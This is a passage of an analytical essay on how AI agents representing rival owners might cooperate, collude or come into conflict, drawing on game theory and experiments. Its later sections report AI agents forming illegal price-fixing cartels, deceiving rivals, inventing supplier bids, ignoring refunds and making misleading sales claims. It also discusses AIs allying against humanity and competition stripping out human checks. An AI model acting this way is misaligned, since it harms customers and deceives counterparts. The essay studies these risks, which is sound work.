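AI agents may have a way around this. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton describes agents that copy themselves and have the copies inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need for a deal. Japan's copy could have confirmed the odds without revealing the war plan. But each side would have to know that the other's copy was genuine, and an AI that can copy itself may also be able to make a convincing fake. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that miscalculation is more likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. The paper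 is about war between AI and humanity, but two governments would have much the same trouble judging each other's systems. Fidelity doesn't help here either, since a faithful diplomat must be truthful to its principal but may bluff everyone else on the principal's behalf.

Fearon's evidence also gives some reason for optimism. A rational leader who sees a rival refuse to back down should become less confident of winning a war, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which a leader had reasoned this way. He suggests that leaders may disagree about their chances more because war is too complicated for them to forecast than because of secrets, in which case better forecasters would disagree less.

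**Promises that nobody can enforce.** Suppose the two states have $100 to divide every year for ten years, and the winner of a war would take all of it. They are equally strong now, but from next year one of them would have a 90% chance of winning a war. If the weakening state fights now, it can expect half of $1,000, minus the $20 cost, or $480. If it waits, fighting next year would be worth only a tenth of the remaining $900, minus $20, or $70, so the stronger state won't have to give it more than $70 in total over those nine years. Even if the weakening state gets the whole $100 this year, it can expect only $170 by waiting, so it fights. An even split every year would give each state $500, but the rising state can't commit to keep splitting the money evenly once it is stronger.

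*Will Competition Over Advanced AI Lead to War?* considers this the more worrying of Fearon's two main reasons in the case of AI, because a country that expects its rival to pull far ahead may attack before that happens. Clifton describes a possible remedy in which the rivals build a new AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Both would need to be confident that it worked as intended and that the other had not kept a stronger system in reserve.

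The remedy also reduces human control. The treaty AI would have to refuse if one of its makers wanted to leave the treaty, much as an AI built to carry out a threat would have to proceed even if its government changed its mind. This loss of control may be worth accepting, but it makes the contents of the treaty extremely important.

One explanation for war is that the stakes cannot be divided. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and only one could have it. Fearon finds this explanation less convincing than others, because states can compensate each other or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that such cases are really commitment problems, because whoever loses the draw has no reason to accept the result unless something forces them to. AI agents could easily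 run a fair lottery and work out suitable compensation, but they couldn't make a loser with a strong army accept the result.

### Playing the check-in game again and again

The boards in the check-in game can't go to war, and they will face each other again next quarter. Suppose each manager keeps the human checks until the rival drops them, and then drops them for good. A board that drops its checks first gains 1 this quarter, because it gets 4 when it could have had 3. In every later quarter it loses 1, because it gets 2 when it could have had 3. If each quarter counts *d* times as much as the one before, the later losses add up to

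*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*)

This is at least 1 if *d* is at least ½, so keeping the checks is stable if the next quarter counts at least half as much as the present one. Impatience lowers *d*, and so does any chance that there won't be a next quarter.

AI agents could help by catching cheats sooner. If a rival needs *n* quarters to notice, the cheat gains for *n* quarters before it starts to lose, so keeping to the arrangement is worthwhile only if *dⁿ* is at least ½. When *d* is 0.9, the arrangement survives a delay of six quarters but not seven.

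But repetition helps only if both players survive to play again. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each want to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate, because he would already be dead. A company might similarly drop its checks, hoping to bankrupt its rival within a quarter. If it succeeded, it would have all 4 units of business and could bring its checks back, for a total of 5 every quarter. If it failed, both companies would go without checks from then on. When *d* is 0.9, a 30% chance of success is enough to justify the attempt. If the chance is above one in three, the attempt is worthwhile however patient the board is. Repeated play is therefore least helpful if one AI company can gain a decisive lead.

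It doesn't guarantee a good result in calmer conditions either. If each manager expects the other to drop the checks every quarter, neither gains by keeping them, so the bad outcome is also stable.

### Agents that read each other's code

Computer programs can cooperate even if they meet only once. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program, and the programs can read each other before they choose. Each board in the check-in game could submit a program that keeps the checks if the other program is identical to it and drops them otherwise.

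If both boards submit this program, the texts match and each board gets 3. If one board submits anything else, the texts differ, so its rival drops the checks and the board that deviated gets at most 2. Neither board can gain by changing its program, so they don't need a court or a second round to enforce the agreement.

The proof assumes that each program can read the other, that each program decides what its company does, and that both boards write exactly the same code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the resulting cooperation "very brittle". Two programs that behave identically will fail to cooperate if one contains an extra line.

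In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a sturdier design. A version for the check-in game would keep the checks unconditionally 5% of the time. Otherwise, it would simulate how the rival's program responds to it and copy that response. Two such programs would run nested simulations of each other until one simulation fell into the 5% and kept the checks. Each program above it would copy that choice, so both companies would keep their checks. A rival that always dropped its checks would average 2.1, compared with 3 for cooperating.

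Real AI systems are much harder to read than these programs. A large model consists of billions of numbers, its owner usually keeps them secret, and even someone who has them can't reliably tell from them what the model will do. A rival could run the model to find out, but would need a genuine copy and possibly a lot of computing power. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to agents with private information and to more than two players. That solves part of the theoretical problem, but in practice an agent would still have to prove which program controls its actions.

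Cooperation is also more likely to fail with more players. Tennenholtz's result holds for any number of players, because all the others punish anyone who deviates. But suppose twenty companies try to run the same program, and each has a 95% chance of installing it correctly. The chance that all twenty match is about 36%, and a single mistake would make the rest drop their checks. Programs that tolerate small differences would help, but they would also make cheating easier.

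A new company is a problem if its owners see no value in human checks. With two companies in the market, those owners get 2 units of business whether both companies keep the checks or both drop them, so the threat that made the original boards cooperate has no effect on them. They would cooperate only if a regulator made them or somebody paid them to.

Even two boards with perfectly readable programs can disagree about which deal to make. Tennenholtz showed that his method can support any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure against hostile opponents. In the check-in game, that amount is 2. Board A might write a program under which B always keeps its checks and A drops its own 40% of the time. A would average 3.4 and B would average 2.2, which is still more than B would get by refusing. Board B would prefer the reverse. If each board submits the program it prefers,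 the texts differ, both companies drop their checks, and both boards get 2.

### Races to commit first

One way to win such a dispute is to make it impossible for yourself to back down. Suppose two AI diplomats have 100 to divide, and a war would leave them both with nothing. If neither binds itself, they split the 100 evenly. If one binds itself to accept no less than 70 and the other finds out in time, the other settles for 30. If both bind themselves in this way, they go to war.

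A diplomat does better, on average, by making the commitment if it thinks its rival is less than 40% likely to have made one. Two diplomats can both reason this way, correctly, and start a war that neither wanted. More intelligence wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because each has to act before it knows what the other has done.

Kokotajlo described this danger in 2019 in *The Commitment Races problem*. Agents that care about results want to commit as early as possible, but committing too early can be disastrous. Another AI researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks that highly intelligent systems would very probably avoid this danger. Kokotajlo hopes so, but he worries that an AI could pick up bad bargaining habits while it is less capable and already be caught in the race by the time it can improve itself.

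Clifton points out that AI systems may become able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other properly or build trustworthy successors. Until then, they would be no better than humans at making peace, though much more dangerous. Taking the time to become more transparent could also put a system at a disadvantage against rivals that didn't. Progress in making commitments believable might make things worse before making them better, because believable threats are more tempting to make.

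As a safeguard, agents could agree that no commitment becomes binding until a waiting period has passed, during which everyone can see it and withdraw their own. They could also agree in advance on what happens if their demands clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, discusses a method that under certain conditions leaves nobody worse off than if they had fully given in. In the example above, each diplomat would get at least 30 even if both had demanded 70. This is much better than a war, but making a clash less harmful could tempt both to demand more. The agents would also have to adopt such a method early, since an agent that has already bound itself may have no reason to agree to it.

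### Who should design the cooperation?

Kosoy suggested in 2021 that people could leave much of this work to the AIs. If each AI is aligned with its own principal, it has a reason to redesign itself to cooperate, provided it sees even a small chance that others will do the same.

Tennenholtz's program shows why this is plausible. A manager that always drops the checks could switch to the matching program at little risk. If the rival still always drops its checks, the programs don't match and the board gets 2, as before. If the rival has switched too, the board gets 3. With a 10% chance that the rival has switched, the board gains 0.1 on average, so switching is worthwhile if the board loses less than that in making the change.

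But this works only if the AIs have the same program in mind. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could still have failed to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis. They might have had different ideas of a fair deal, or different starting assumptions about whether the other was bluffing. If they tried to agree on a fair method for choosing a deal, each method would favour one of them, and they would have to bargain over the method, which Torges calls "incompatibility problems all the way down".

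Torges finds some evidence from humans in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Students at Western universities typically offer 42–48%, but average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. An AI that had learned to expect half might refuse an offer that another AI considered generous. AIs trained separately could develop such differences without anyone intending it.

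He therefore thinks developers should settle these matters before their systems meet. Developers know less than future AIs will about who would gain from an arrangement, so they have less to fight over. They could train their systems to be compatible or build one system together. But he admits that they may fail too, because each developer prefers the arrangement that suits it best. A company that releases a series of models may even accept a few clashes in the hope that its rival will give way.

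Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a related reason to act early: some good deals depend on nobody knowing how things will turn out. For example, two countries that each have an even chance of leading in AI might both promise that the winner will share a third of its gains. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. But people who make agreements early have not had much time to think about what they want.

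Kosoy's argument is persuasive for problems that AIs can work on calmly and revise later. Torges is more convincing about commitments that nobody can undo, since even a skilled negotiator can't help if its predecessor has already made an irrevocable threat. Developers could sensibly stop early systems from making such commitments and leave most of the remaining design work to later systems, but this still requires rival developers to show the same restraint.

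Christiano thinks coordination among reasonably aligned AIs will be very similar to coordination among humans, while Critch thinks it will be different in kind. If Christiano is right, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Montreal Protocol are useful guides to what AI diplomats might achieve. AIs' ability to read each other's code and copy themselves supports Critch's view, but their disputes over who gets the better deal would be familiar to human diplomats.

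### Cooperation against outsiders

An agreement between two parties can be bad for everyone else. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* mentions shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A seller gains nothing by cutting its price if all the others immediately do the same, so they can all charge what a monopolist would. The two petrol stations in the earlier price war could end it this way, but drivers would pay more. AI managers that could read each other's code might do the same without an advertised promise or a phone call that a competition authority could discover.

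The same skills could help powerful people cooperate against everyone else. Two governments with faithful AIs might end their arms race and also agree not to help each other's dissidents. Both governments would be better off, at the expense of their citizens.

*A Common-Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* argues that AIs with different goals could ally against humanity as a whole, even if they had no loyalty to each other and couldn't read each other's code. Faithful AIs would have no reason to ally against their own principals, but they might ally against people who have no AI to represent them. Bringing those people into the agreement would add parties to satisfy and demands that could clash.

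## What machine agents do when they compete for their owners

Rival owners have let machines trade for them on stock exchanges for decades. More recently, researchers have had language models share fisheries, run vending machines and haggle over used bicycles. Most of these agents are much simpler or weaker than the AI diplomats Duvenaud imagines, but we can observe what they do.

### The race for microseconds

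*The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) describes investments in trading speed, including a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that a company finished in 2010. The cable cut the round trip for a message from 16 thousandths of a second to 13.

This small saving is valuable because exchanges process messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. Suppose a dealer offers to sell a share at £10.00, and then a price jump in another market makes the share worth £10.02. The dealer's program tries to cancel the offer while other firms' programs try to buy at the old price. A firm that is a millionth of a second ahead gets the 2p. Dealers lose some of these races and make up for it by charging everyone slightly more to trade.

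In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015) blame the race on the exchanges' rule, which rewards orders for arriving first. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical chance to profit from a gap between two closely linked prices lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each chance barely changed. Firms therefore had to keep getting faster to earn the same profit. The three propose that exchanges hold auctions at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, so that orders compete on price and arriving slightly earlier gives almost no advantage.

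Ordinary market records don't show who lost these races. To identify the losers as well as the winners, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange from 43 days in 2015, including orders and cancellations that came too late. Races for a large British company's shares took place about once a minute and typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races cost investors about 0.005% of what they traded, or 50p on a £10,000 order. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets.

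Pension funds and other investors bear much of this cost, while the fastest firms presumably still make money after paying for their equipment, so not every principal loses. The race is more informative about control. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long as a typical race, so a firm that had someone approve each trade would lose every time. Competition has removed human checks from individual trades, as it does in the check-in game. But the owners still control the business as a whole, because they set limits in advance and can switch their programs off. Exchanges could also change the rule for everyone, though most have kept it, and they earn money by selling fast connections.

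### Price-fixing by machine

Machines can also compete too little. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated rival firms that left their prices to a simple learning algorithm. Each algorithm tried out prices, tracked the resulting profits and gradually settled on whatever earned most in the long run. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate and they couldn't communicate, but they consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level.

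If one algorithm cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while, and then all of them gradually raised prices again. The threat of such a price war made undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues got similar results when they changed the number of firms or gave the firms different costs. The algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of training rounds, though, so a real firm would have to train them in a simulation first. The algorithms served their owners well at the customers' expense, without anyone losing control of anything.

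Language models can propose a cartel. In 2026 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run simulated vending machines, set GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 against each other. According to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately undercut them by charging $2.14. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also broke agreements, invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

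Andon Labs had told each model to make more money than the others. Under that instruction, a rival's loss helps a model as much as its own gain, so the test is a poor guide to how agents would behave if their owners only wanted a good profit. Sol was arguably faithful, since it deceived its rivals and not its owner. But cartels are illegal in many countries, and most owners would want to know before their agent started one.

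### Training models to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, named after Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win over an audience makes it less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for US congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. Another model played an audience of 20 people, who chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning versions and, in a second method, also on the audience's comments.

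The table shows the results of the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its untrained self exceeded 50%. The last two columns show how many of its texts contained false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Gain (percentage points) | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales** | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| **Sales** | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
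| **Elections** | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| **Elections** | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| **Social media** | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| **Social media** | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The gain in sales carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The harm is less dramatic than the headline figures suggest. The 188.6% rise in disinformation was from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, and its misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to about 13 in 1,024. The paper's summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods.

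El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by age, income and similar facts. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements did not on average. Real customers might also discover that a claim was false and stop buying, which the simulated ones couldn't do.

One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The model was unfaithful if the seller wanted honest advertising, but if the seller was happy to lie for a slightly better chance of a sale, it did what its owner wanted at the customer's expense. Even an honest seller would end up with this model, because the training rewards persuasion and never penalises falsehood. The seller might not notice, since more than 97% of the pitches would still be accurate.

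The experiment shows that sellers have an incentive to start a race to the bottom, but not how far it would go, because El and Zou never let rival sellers keep retraining their models in response to each other. If all the sellers did this, they might end up with no advantage over each other and more false claims in circulation, but they would still be in charge of their firms. The results on elections are more relevant to control, because voters who believe false claims have less real influence over what their government does.

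When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on campaign statements, OpenAI's system rejected the job. They found no such restriction on sales or social media. A supplier that serves many competitors can therefore enforce a limit that none of them would adopt alone, as long as those competitors can't switch to an open model.

### A shared lake and a shared battery

Much of the research on how language models share resources builds on GovSim, a simulation introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one version, five copies of a model fish in a lake where the stock doubles every month, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. When the lake is full, each can catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15 instead, the remaining 25 tonnes grow back to only 50, and the safe catch for the next month is halved.

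All but the most powerful models of the time failed to sustain the shared resource, and even the best succeeded in less than 54% of runs. Letting the agents talk to each other was very important. Telling each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the safe amount also helped. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) tested this prompt again. Some agents had apparently overfished because they hadn't worked out the consequences, rather than because they had decided to exploit the others.

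*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in newer models. Four copies of the same model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) each managed electricity for a user who had too much by day and too little at night. They could draw on a shared reserve that replenished fastest when it was about half full. Each agent was instructed to keep its own supply going, and the agents couldn't communicate.

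All three models preserved the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest rate of replenishment. When demand was 20% higher, the agents needed to cut back but kept drawing too much. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve fell below the level at which it recovered fastest, and the same agents had to rely more on backup energy.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that four purely selfish users would preserve the reserve, even without communicating, if each round counted 95% as much as the one before. The models behaved like users who cared much less about the future. They served their own users badly, and better planning would have been enough to prevent the damage, so this was not a trap that catches agents who are both faithful and competent.

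### Whether better reasoning helps

Better reasoning often makes models less generous. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) tested this by varying how much GPT-4o reasoned before it acted. The model played one round in a group of four, in which each player could keep its points or contribute them to a common pool. Five or six steps of reasoning reduced its rate of cooperation by about 60%, and asking it to reflect on its answer had almost the same effect.

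*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared how much different models contributed to a shared pool. Seven agents played 15 rounds and received 20 tokens in each. Each token contributed grew to 1.6 tokens, which the group shared equally, so in a group of seven the contributor got back 0.23. Agents could choose to join a group whose members rewarded and punished each other. The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens per round on average, while OpenAI's reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. People in a similar experiment had contributed 18.3.

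The agents in that experiment had no stated goal, so it is unclear whether the free-riders were letting anyone down. If an owner wants as many tokens as possible, an agent that keeps its tokens is doing its job. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed this ambiguity by telling six models to maximise their own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first, and only the oldest, GPT-4o, often cooperated.

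They then changed the rules so that players could gain by cooperating. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In another, they met new partners but could see how those partners had behaved before. A third version offered a mediator, a program that chose moves for everyone who signed up to it. A fourth let players sign contracts that made payments depend on what each of them did. The players designed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

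The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The last column shows what happened in a simulation where models that scored well became more common.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 7% | 2% |
| **Partners' records visible** | 23–32% | not tested |
| **Repeated play** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediator** | 70% | 100% |
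| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

With a mediator, Gemini 3 Flash collected 87% of the cooperative gain, compared with 24% for GPT-4o, which had been the most generous model without one. This is good evidence for the view that capable agents will overcome collective-action failures. The models mostly justified cooperation by their own interests and didn't become kinder. So the answer to Duvenaud's question about whether greater intelligence makes cooperation easier may depend on whether agents can make binding agreements.

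But the experiment had built-in contract enforcement, and only two or three agents played at a time. Rival companies or countries would have to agree on who enforces their contracts. The weak results with visible records are also a concern, because agents in a large market will often deal with strangers.

A model may know how to preserve a resource and still fail to do so. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B and o4-mini scored almost perfectly on several tests of reasoning about a shared pool, but their pools ran out sooner than those of GPT-4o and o3.

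In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to help each other in a setting where helping did not disadvantage the helper. Several capable models still withheld information, though small rewards for sharing helped. This was a failure to follow instructions rather than a collective-action failure, so it is a reason to be careful about treating today's models as stand-ins for faithful agents.

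### What owners ask for

Researchers wrote the instructions in these experiments, but in practice owners would choose them. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) describes experiments in which Celso de Melo and colleagues studied how 1,225 volunteers instructed self-driving cars when personal and collective interests conflicted. The volunteers programmed the cars to cooperate more than the volunteers did when driving themselves, apparently because programming made them focus less on the immediate reward. One of the researchers, Jonathan Gratch, had expected machines to make people more selfish, according to the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*.

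That is encouraging about the first instructions people might give. But a driver in a computer experiment doesn't go out of business for being generous. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens when users see that other people's agents are doing better. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote strategies for users who wanted to benefit either the group or themselves. The 512 simulated users then tended to copy the model and instruction of anyone who earned more.

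The table shows how well the population eventually did, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| **Paying into a shared fund** | 65% | 4% |
| **Preventing a shared disaster** | 57% | 23% |
| **Harvesting a shared resource** | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, between 81% and 91% of users ended up giving selfish instructions. Group size matters because each unit a user puts into the shared fund is doubled and split among the whole group. That user gets back half a unit in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups of only generous users can also do well enough for others to copy them.

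This experiment comes the closest of these to a race among faithful agents, because the agents broadly followed their users' wishes and most of the users still lost. But the agents couldn't talk, recognise each other or sign contracts, which rules out the methods that worked best in *CoopEval*. The simulated users also cared only about their payoffs. They lost welfare but kept control of their agents, since any user could give a new instruction at any time, even if one user doing so alone would do little good.

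Willis and colleagues mention a real case of the same kind. Programs that collect training data for AI models have competed so aggressively to download from small code-hosting sites that some of the sites went down.

### Unequal negotiators

Kulveit predicts that people with weaker AI representatives will lose out to those with stronger ones. Anthropic ran a small test of this in December 2025, in a market for its employees' second-hand belongings. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees with $100 each to spend told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then haggled with each other without asking for approval. In the market whose deals people carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and together they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

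For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial because the average price was about $20. Opus users also made about two more deals each. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference.

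The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The participants were volunteers at the company that makes both models, and they were trading with colleagues, so the gap could be larger or smaller elsewhere. Because one person's loss was another's gain, the result is weak evidence that humans as a whole would lose anything. But it bears on whether people would act in time to keep control. Greenblatt wants everyone to have a competitive AI representative, and people who can't tell that theirs is losing have little reason to demand a better one.

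Anthropic designed the market to run without human checks, so the employees had none to give up. A second trial could let each person decide whether their agent must ask them before closing a deal. If people who kept this check lost deals to faster rivals, researchers could measure how much they lost and how many then dropped the check.
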